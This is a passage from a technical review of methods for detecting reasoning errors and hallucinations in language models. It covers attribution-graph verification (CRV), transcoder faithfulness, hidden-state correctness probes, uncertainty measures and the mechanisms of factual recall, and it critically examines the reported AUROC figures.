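$f$ lists the activations of the features, TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, and $\hat{m}$ is the transcoder's imitation of the MLP's output. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, of which at most 128 could be active for any token. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it. For example, one feature might respond to multiplication.

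The second stage builds an *attribution graph* for the last token of each step. Besides the input tokens, active features and output logits, it has error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect on the target of one unit of that activation. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the target's input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that developed this kind of graph, hold the model's attention patterns fixed at their values for the given prompt. With that simplification, the incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its input. The full graphs are too large to use, so Zhao and colleagues keep the nodes and edges that account for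 about 80% of the influence on the output.

The third stage turns each graph into a fixed list of numbers, which fall into three groups:

- Global statistics count the active features and record the top token's probability and the entropy of the output.
- Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are, and how they are spread over the layers.
- Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as the share of possible edges that exist and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

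In the fourth stage, a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learns from labelled examples to predict whether a step is correct. Zhao and colleagues used three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For the two kinds of expression, a program and a larger model (Llama 3.3 70B Instruct) each labelled every step as correct or incorrect, and the dataset included only steps with matching labels. For the word problems, the larger model alone labelled the steps.

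### How well the graphs separate right steps from wrong ones

The table gives CRV's AUROC for each combination of training and test data. The second column shows the AUROC of the best of ten other methods, including certainty scores, Chain-of-Embedding and probes.

| Tested on | Best other method | CRV trained on Boolean logic | CRV trained on arithmetic | CRV trained on word problems | CRV trained on all three |
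|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Word problems | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

CRV beat every other method when it was trained and tested on the same kind of problem. It scored highest on arithmetic, at 0.92, compared with 0.76 for energy, a score computed from the final logits. Its lead was slightly larger on Boolean logic and about half as large on word problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that errors stand out in rule-based tasks because the computations are very uniform. But CRV reached only 0.76 on Boolean logic, which is just as rule-based as arithmetic. That figure is uncertain because the Boolean test set contained only about 50 wrong steps.

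The probes were weak baselines, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56. On Boolean logic and word problems, they worked best at layer 0, which holds the unprocessed token embeddings, so they had learned little beyond which words a step contained.

The shape of the graph contributed less than the method's name suggests. On arithmetic, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.91 without the topological statistics, to 0.90 without the global ones and to 0.88 without the node statistics. The groups overlap, so these drops understate how well each could predict correctness alone, but how strongly features fire seems to matter more than how they connect. The global group also includes two measures of certainty, so CRV doesn't measure only pathway regularity.

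Some of the signal is present before the model writes the step. With graphs taken from the last token of the previous step, AUROC was 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.70 on word problems. The word-problem figure is the same for graphs taken after the step, so on those problems the classifier may be detecting that a step is likely to be hard rather than a flaw in how the model carried it out. On arithmetic, difficulty can't fully explain the result, because CRV still outperformed the other methods when Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately.

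As on Boolean logic, errors on arithmetic are so rare that even a detector with a good AUROC raises many false alarms. Of every 10,000 arithmetic steps, only 120 (1.2%) were wrong. At the threshold that catches 95% of these errors (114), CRV also flags 37% of the correct steps (about 3,660), so only 3% of the flagged steps are errors. On word problems, where 6.6% of steps were wrong, catching 95% of the errors means flagging 80% of the correct steps. Errors then make up 7.8% of the flagged steps, only slightly more than their share of all steps.

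Higher thresholds miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. Averaged over thresholds, precision was 29% on arithmetic and 14% on word problems, compared with 1.2% and 6.6% for flagging at random. Switching to a random forest classifier with the same statistics raised the arithmetic figure to 44%.

CRV is better at identifying correct steps than at catching errors. At the 95% threshold, about 6,200 of 10,000 arithmetic steps pass, and 99.9% of those are right. On word problems, only about 1,900 of 10,000 steps pass, and 98% of those are right.

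### Signatures that do not transfer

When CRV was trained on one kind of problem and tested on another, it beat the best other method only from arithmetic to Boolean logic, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.59. Its AUROC was 0.57 from arithmetic to word problems, even though grade-school word problems consist largely of arithmetic, and 0.44 from Boolean logic to word problems, which is worse than guessing. Probes on hidden states also transfer poorly between kinds of problems.

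Training a classifier on all three kinds of problem restored most of the performance. AUROC was 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on word problems, close to the results of the specialized classifiers, but on Boolean logic it dropped from 0.76 to 0.65. A classifier can learn several task-specific patterns without finding anything that errors have in common, so training on all three doesn't help with a kind of problem missing from the training data.

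*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to single lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B-it and had the same difficulty. AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 for the best other method. When the classifier was trained on one language and tested on another, AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. The paper describes this as robust generalization, which is hard to accept because the programming tasks were translations of one another, so the classifier failed to detect errors in the same problems written in a different syntax. The study supports CRV on a second model, but it is not an independent replication because the two papers share a lead author. Its labels also came from GPT-4o rather than from running the code.

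### Switching off a multiplication feature

Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair errors. In one example, the model had to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)), which equals 147. It correctly began with 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 before adding the 7 inside the outer parentheses, which gave 105.

CRV flagged the second step based on statistics that showed an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this activation to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the error and held that feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, followed by 7 × 21 = 147.

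A second repair amplified a feature instead of suppressing one. For (-(5+(4\*9))), the model reached 41 and then computed −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41, the right answer.

These experiments show that a single feature can determine which operation the model performs. They are weaker evidence that the graph-wide patterns CRV detects cause errors. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so turning it off may mainly make the word "Multiply" less likely, leaving addition as the obvious alternative. Zhao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and report no success rate over many errors. It would also help to know how many correct multiplications the same change would spoil, and whether turning off other features of similar strength ever fixes the answer. In *CodeCircuit*, suppressing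 a middle-layer feature also corrected an error, a faulty line in a binary search.

### Wrong steps inside the cloud of correct ones

Zhao and colleagues reduced the graph statistics to two dimensions and plotted every step as a point. The wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider cloud of correct ones, and part of the cloud contained only correct steps. Zhao and colleagues call the errors "near misses" because the graphs of many wrong steps closely resemble those of correct steps.

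Suppose, as an idealized case, that half of the correct steps lie in the correct-only region and the other half are mixed with all the errors. At the word problems' error rate of 6.6%, 1,000 steps would include 467 correct steps in the correct-only region, and 467 correct steps and 66 errors in the mixed region, where 12% of steps would therefore be wrong. The AUROC would be 0.75, not far from the measured 0.70. Some graphs would be good evidence that a step is right, but no graph would show that a step is wrong, because the computations in the errors would all occur in correct steps too.

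The interpretation is less certain, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the full set of statistics, as they largely are on arithmetic. The word-problem data also contains about 14 correct steps for every wrong one, so the correct steps would spread further even if both groups came from the same distribution. In the code study, He and colleagues found the reverse, with correct lines clustered inside a wider cloud of wrong ones, but they describe this as consistent with the earlier result.

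CRV has also not been tested on one of the most coherent kinds of error, a sound computation that starts from a false premise. Once the model has written 7 × 14 = 98, for example, the next step, 98 + 7 = 105, is a correct addition that leads to a wrong answer. It is unclear whether to call such steps correct, so Zhao and colleagues removed all steps after the first error from their data, which makes the experiment cleaner.

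Other studies have found both regular and irregular errors. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset from models that consult retrieved documents. The graphs of correct answers were deeper and denser on average, while those of incorrect answers depended on a few central nodes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes an extreme case from a mathematics benchmark, in which the marker at the start of the text drove the incorrect answer and most of the reasoning had little influence.

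By contrast, *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined 69 failures of a diffusion language model on puzzles that require a chain of facts. This kind of model refines a whole passage over several rounds. The wrong answers still depended on the relevant facts and not on the distractors, so checking whether the model used the right evidence would not have caught them.

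### What a replacement model can show about the original

An attribution graph describes a model whose MLPs have been replaced with transcoders, and that model can differ from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the two match in an 18-layer model. With their largest set of cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, the most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Per-layer transcoders, the kind CRV uses, matched less often.

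To close the gap, researchers add the transcoders' errors back in as fixed corrections. The resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only for the prompt used to compute the corrections, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. Even on that prompt, the two models may reach the output in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to both models. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers.

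The graphs also omit part of the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. In this sense, an attribution graph is not a computational graph, although the title of the CRV paper uses that term.

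Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to the option's label but not to the knowledge that 1945 was correct. The same limitation could matter for (7\*((5+9)+7)), where the model had to choose which 7 to combine with 14.

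The choice of transcoder also affects the graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations with the same output. CRV's per-layer transcoders avoid this problem but have others.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of per-layer transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. At about the width that CRV uses, only 16,500 of some 128,000 features had a close match in the second run, and features without a match accounted for 78% of activations. Most of the stable features were near copies of single neurons in the original MLP. Many nodes in an attribution graph may therefore depend on the transcoder's random starting values.

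The evidence for arithmetic features seems stronger. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match neurons known to perform addition. Removing these features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

CRV's explanations of individual errors depend on whether its features are faithful, but its AUROC figures don't, since a classifier needs only some reliable difference between the graphs of right and wrong steps. Retraining CRV's transcoders from different starting values would show whether it still flags the same steps and attributes the errors to the same features. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders further on chat data, which changed AUROC by less than 0.02 on all three kinds of problem, but this training started from the features already learned.

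## Hallucination probes that read hidden states

CRV's classifier uses a researcher-designed summary of the model's computation. A simpler approach is to train a probe directly on the hidden state. Probes were weak baselines in the CRV experiments, with AUROCs barely above chance, but other studies report 0.75 to 0.95, and many researchers have concluded that models internally represent when they are wrong. However, a probe learns whatever pattern separates correct from incorrect answers in its training data, and that pattern may not be coherence. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of coherence until someone identifies the pattern.

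### Building a correctness probe

Researchers collect a model's answers to many questions, mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and save one hidden state $h$ per answer. Most then fit a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training fits a constant $b$ and a vector $w$ with one weight for each number in the hidden state. The score therefore depends only on how far the hidden state lies along one direction. A probe with thousands of weights can memorize a small training set, so researchers restrict the weights or compress the hidden state before training, and test the probe on new questions.

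The token at which a probe reads the hidden state determines what information the probe can use. At the last token of the prompt, the model has written nothing, so the hidden state can reflect only the question. At the end of a response, it can also reflect the answer, so the probe may be checking an answer instead of predicting one. It is easy to read the hidden state after the answer has appeared without realizing it. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and at first cut each response to a logic problem just before the line marked "final answer". In 56% of the responses, the text before the cut already stated the correct conclusion.

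Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by trying many of them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that picking the best of 29 layers makes a probe look slightly better than its baseline even when there is no signal.

Correctness labels come from comparing the output with a reference answer, running a program's tests, or asking another model to judge. These labels can be misleading. When Kirin stopped each response at 224 tokens, 60.6% of Ouro-RLTT's answers to the GSM8K word problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct. Many of the responses marked wrong at the lower limit were unfinished, so a probe trained on those labels would partly predict response length.

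The last choice is which baseline to compare the probe against. A probe that is right 75% of the time is unimpressive if 74% of the answers are correct, because always predicting "correct" does almost as well. A more demanding baseline also uses the question, the text of the answer and the model's certainty. Much of the disagreement about probes arises because researchers include different information in their baselines.

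### The claim that models know when they are wrong

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) presented SAPLMA, a detector that classifies statements as true or false from hidden states. The results led Azaria and Mitchell to suggest that a model may "know" when it hallucinates, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann found that negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. The detector seemed to have learned something like "true and contains no negation".

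In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues placed probes on the tokens of the answer itself and made the stronger claim that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. They also found that such probes did well on familiar data but poorly on new kinds of data, according to *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Some of this hidden knowledge is also visible in the output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. This gap was smaller for invalid conclusions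 but always favoured "YES". Moving the threshold for a "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the gap was less than 0.01 AUROC.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Microscope* that a simple classifier can predict from the first output token whether a model's answer is correct, with about 75% accuracy. They tested six models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each method. The first method always predicts the more common outcome, and the second asks the model how confident it is in its answer. The last uses logit-lens readings, including each layer's entropy and its ranking of the token the model eventually chose.

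| Model | More common outcome | Asking the model | Hidden states | Logit-lens readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 59.9 | 67.9 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1 | 63.4 | 70.2 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5 | 76.2 | 78.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7 | 72.7 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5 | 65.2 | 74.9 | 72.9 |

For each model, the better of the last two methods beats always predicting the more common outcome, by between 5 points (Gemma 2 9B) and 21.5 points (Qwen 2.5 7B). For Llama 3 8B, asking the model worked at least as well as reading its hidden states. The logit-lens readings are the most relevant to coherence because several of them measure agreement between layers. They did best on both Llama 2 models, but they also include measures of certainty, and the classifier could treat any pattern in them as a sign of error.

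Higher scores come from more controlled data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on paired examples, and logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952. Almost all of the signal was a difference between the average hidden states of hallucinated and other examples. Removing the direction of that difference reduced detection to chance. The signal is therefore simple, at least in paired data, but this result doesn't show what it represents.

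### Reading uncertainty from hidden states

Other methods begin with a definition of uncertainty. EigenScore, part of a 2024 method called INSIDE, measures sample agreement without comparing the wording of the samples. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, describe the calculation. The model answers the same question $m$ times, and researchers save the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each answer. They then compute how widely these states spread:

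$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the $m$ hidden states, and the small term $\alpha I$ keeps the determinant from being zero. The score rises as the answers become more scattered. The method needs no correctness labels, but it scores the question rather than each answer, so it can't identify which answer is right. When Campos and colleagues used it to predict which programming problems a model would solve, it had no consistent advantage over methods that run the model once.

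Semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling once trained. Kossen and colleagues (2024) computed semantic entropy from samples, then trained a probe to predict it from one hidden state. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) explain in *Grounding Probes* that the probe uses the hidden state at either the last token of the prompt or the second-last token of the response, while sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer. Because the probe is trained to predict agreement among samples, it estimates a kind of coherence, unlike SAPLMA.

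The *ICR Probe* of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compares two parts of the same layer. Attention scores show which tokens a layer draws on. If attention is driving the update $u_i^{\ell}$ to token $i$'s hidden state, the update should point towards the hidden states of those tokens. Zhang and colleagues first measure how far it points towards each token $j$:

$$p_{ij}^{\ell} = \frac{u_i^{\ell}\cdot h_j^{\ell}}{\lVert h_j^{\ell}\rVert}$$

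A softmax turns these values into a distribution, and the method computes its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the attention scores. The divergence is low when the two agree, and a high value suggests that the feed-forward network is adding information stored in the model's weights. Averaging over tokens gives one number per layer, and a small neural network learns to predict hallucinations from these numbers.

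Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each with four question sets. Averaging their 12 results gives:

| Method | Trained to predict | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | (no training) | 0.63 | 0.53–0.78 |
| Length-normalized entropy | (no training) | 0.68 | 0.59–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Sample agreement | 0.69 | 0.64–0.78 |
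| SAPLMA | Correctness | 0.76 | 0.69–0.82 |
| ICR Probe | Correctness | 0.79 | 0.73–0.84 |

The semantic entropy probe, which was trained on sample agreement, barely beat entropy, while both methods trained on correctness did clearly better. Part of the difference may be that the semantic entropy probe estimates its target imperfectly. But the comparison suggests that the hidden states contain useful information about errors beyond sample agreement. The ICR Probe's lead doesn't show that agreement between attention and updates indicates a correct answer, since its network may learn to associate agreement with correct answers in one layer and with errors in another.

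### Recognizing the task instead of the error

Dubanowska and colleagues found that task type alone could explain some good scores. They studied RAGTruth, a benchmark in which models answer questions, summarize documents or turn structured data into prose, always from a supplied source. Hallucinations appeared in 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-prose responses, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-prose response, regardless of its content, had an AUROC of 0.71. This is about the same as SAPLMA (0.70) and the semantic entropy probe (0.71), and close to the best specialized detector, ReDeEP (0.75).

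The data-to-prose prompts contain JSON, a standard format for structured data, and a linear probe could identify them perfectly from LLaMA-2 7B's hidden states. Within the data-to-prose task, one version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of only 0.40.

Detectors that rely on such clues should fail on data without them. Dubanowska and colleagues found that they did when they trained or tuned five methods on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about text passages. The AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. The AUROC of plain logistic regression on hidden states fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

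Like CRV on word problems, a probe may only be recognizing which questions are hard. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as they solved 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.84, but this fell to 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone.

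Differences in problem difficulty could explain most of the gap between chance and the AUROC of 0.84. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so easy problems made up 73% of its correct answers and 18% of its wrong ones. Predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.73 − 0.18)/2, or about 0.77, even though these two labels ignore variation in difficulty within each group. David stopped responses at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some of the "wrong" answers may be unfinished.

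Kazei controlled for the question by training a second classifier on its wording, length, subject and expected difficulty. When Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions, a probe reading the hidden state before the first output token predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than this classifier, a difference within the variation between test runs. The probe did much better at telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers.

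Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. On two other sets of factual questions, its hidden states added 21 to 25 points, and the probe kept 81% of its advantage when Kazei applied it to a different set without retraining. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, while the reports on the other models describe no such step. If that explains the difference, an internal correctness signal may depend on whether training gave the model a use for one. Qwen3-1.7B labeled the answers for all the models, though, so the Llama result is worth repeating with a stronger judge.

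### Two answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on one problem and one of ten on another. A score that only distinguishes the easier problem from the harder one has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but it does no better than chance at telling right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

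Kirin made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin's probe read three of those layers on each loop. Each question gave a few facts and rules, and the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin found that some responses had already stated an answer before the original cutoff, so it used only the first 48 tokens of each response and excluded any in which a detector found an answer by that point.

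On the first 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's certainty. A second set of 1,164 questions tested whether question difficulty explained this result, using a baseline that included the prompt's length, the number of deduction steps and other facts about the question. The baseline alone reached 0.681 and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of about 0.05 over the baseline (95% interval −0.01 to 0.11).

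Kirin's test data contained 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of these pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty therefore can't fully explain the probe's performance, at least on this task.

But a classifier that only counts words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, so the signal wasn't confined to the hidden states. The probe also worked mainly when the wrong response was going to state its answer sooner than the right one. It was right in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model may be moving quickly towards a wrong answer, which would show in both its text and its hidden states. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a related model, which is too close to chance to tell whether it works in either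 case.

Results were similar for code with larger models. Campos and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write several programs for each problem, then trained a predictor of which programs would pass the tests. When they trained the predictor on one programming language and tested it on another, AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs but only from 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. The predictor's scores were more useful for finding problems that needed checking than for choosing a program.

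### What survives a change of programming task

Campos and colleagues also asked each model whether its own programs were correct and trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was right. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles. The same probe scored 0.48 on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.48.

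They then tried to find the part of the hidden state that causes the verdict. They copied a six-dimensional component of the hidden state from one program's run into another's and adjusted which component they copied until the second verdict matched the first. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on this component held up better than an ordinary probe when the programming language changed (0.73 against 0.67). In gpt-oss-20b, it had no such advantage. At some layers of gpt-oss-20b, the component controlled the verdict but carried almost no information about whether the verdict was correct. Copying it produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on it was close to chance at predicting correctness in a new language.

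Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested whether cleaner training examples would help. Like Lee and colleagues, they studied the difference between two average hidden states:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}$$

A program scores higher the further its hidden state lies along $v$. The method's weakness is that $v$ contains every systematic difference between the two groups, such as style or length. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made pairs of programs that differed by a single fault, for example a plus sign changed to a minus. They computed $v$ in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

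On new pairs of this kind from BigCodeBench, the direction identified the correct program 83.3% of the time. But it picked the correct program from four independently written candidates only 19.6% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. A direction computed from ordinary failed attempts scored 56.7% on the same task. On HumanEval, which has simpler problems, the gap was much smaller, 47.6% against 52.8%. Recognizing a damaged copy of a correct program is evidently a different task from judging an unfamiliar program, even though both training sets use the same labels.

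### Probes on another model's hidden states

Rathmayr and colleagues probe the hidden states of a second model, the observer, so they don't need those of the model that wrote the response. The observer reads the source documents, the question and the finished response. The probe then uses the average of the observer's hidden states over the response to predict whether any of it lacks support in the documents.

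The probe was trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses. It had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with four observers, and it worked on responses from six models. Asking the observers the same question directly gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73. Task type can't explain this result, because the probe's AUROC was also 0.86 to 0.88 within data-to-prose, 0.86 to 0.87 within question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 within summarization. RAGTruth therefore contains a signal that a probe can learn, although Dubanowska and colleagues found little of it within single tasks.

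The observer did not generate the response, so its hidden states can reflect only the text and its relation to the documents, not how coherently the original model computed it. An observer probe's success therefore doesn't show anything about internal coherence in the model that wrote the answer, and it raises the question of how much an ordinary probe also gets from the text. Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features of an answer matched or beat hidden-state probes on new data when models generated answers in the usual way. Rathmayr and colleagues did not compare the observer with the original model on the same responses, which would be a direct test. Their labels also record whether the documents support a response, not whether it is true, so a response that faithfully repeats a document's error is still labeled as supported.

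### A second-order confidence signal

A successful probe shows that some learnable feature of the hidden states correlates with correctness in the data tested. To count that feature as coherence, researchers would have to define it without correctness labels, and show that it still separates right from wrong answers on new data and among questions of equal difficulty. Most correctness probes fail the first test, and many fail the second. The best candidate for a signal of coherence comes from experiments on how models check their own answers.

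*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) takes its theory from neuroscience. In a first-order system, the same signal selects an answer and determines confidence in it, so a model that always outputs its top choice has no basis for rejecting that choice. A second-order system also evaluates the finished answer in a partly separate process. This evaluation can disagree with the signal that selected the answer, which would be a sign of error.

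Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence. The model then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct and gave a second answer. The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the line break right after the first answer, before the instruction to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.96 which ones the model would reject. The best combination of outward signals, such as log-probability and stated confidence, reached 0.72.

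The hidden state also helped predict which errors the model could fix. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were correct. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.61, while the outward signals did no better than chance (0.48). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.77 for the probe and 0.57 for the outward signals. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because the probe still helped after Kumaran and colleagues added an estimate of whether the model knew the answer.

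An intervention showed that the model can use this information. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, Gemma almost lost its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the layer-30 hidden state at the line break recovered about three quarters of that ability. Removing the same state from an intact prompt did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

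The evidence for a separate evaluation is less firm. Kumaran and colleagues note that the direction for detecting errors is almost perpendicular to the one for knowing the answer, but this is weak evidence because unrelated or noisy directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Teplica and colleagues disabled parts of eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and found that changes that affected accuracy mostly affected a confidence probe too. They concluded that confidence comes mainly from the process that produces the answer rather than from a separate evaluation. The two results are compatible because Teplica and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the question, before there was an answer to evaluate. They also excluded confidently wrong answers, the cases in which a separate evaluation would matter most, from one of their main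 analyses.

When Gemma evaluated its own answers, it accepted 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its initial answers were correct, about 82% of the answers it accepted were correct, and about 84% of the few it rejected were wrong. If coherence means that the model's evaluation supports its answer, then incoherence is strong evidence of an error, but coherence raises the chance that the answer is right by only six points.

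The errors that pass such checks may also be the more serious ones. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a calibrated correctness probe overlooked errors caused by gaps in a model's capabilities more often than near misses. This may be because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to detect its error.

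## False answers produced by ordinary recall

Some errors pass internal checks because the model produces them much as it produces correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that this happens when a false answer comes from an association the model learned in training. In their view, hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question, not whether the answer is true. The relevant kind of coherence here is pathway regularity, which a false answer has if it depends on the subject through the same components as a correct one.

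### How a model recalls a fact

The account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) complete phrases such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Recall takes three steps:

1. Early layers enrich the subject. Feed-forward networks add related information to the hidden state at the subject's last token. When Geva and colleagues decoded this state in GPT-2 for "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
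2. Attention carries information to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Information about the relation ("is owned by") arrives first, followed by information about the subject.
3. Upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation. In about 70% of cases, Geva and colleagues saw attention heads do this, so the second and third steps overlap in practice.

Geva and colleagues tested the second step by *attention knockout*, which sets chosen attention weights to zero so that one token can't draw on another. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in a few middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. But they used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether models produce wrong answers in the same way.

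### One association, two answers

Cheang and colleagues use the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this association to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". They count the first answer as true, but Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so "taught" would be a better example. The second answer is false because he was born in Honolulu. If the same association produces both answers, the hidden states may not show which one is false. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston can only guess a birthplace, such as Portland.

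They divide answers into three groups:

- *Factual associations* are correct answers.
- *Associated hallucinations* are false answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject.
- *Unassociated hallucinations* are false answers that do not.

To sort the false answers, Cheang and colleagues block attention to the subject tokens and measure how far the output distribution moves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $p$ for the original distribution and $\tilde{p}$ for the one after blocking, a false answer counts as associated if

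$$\mathrm{JS}(p, \tilde{p}) > \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{JS}(p_i, \tilde{p}_i)$$

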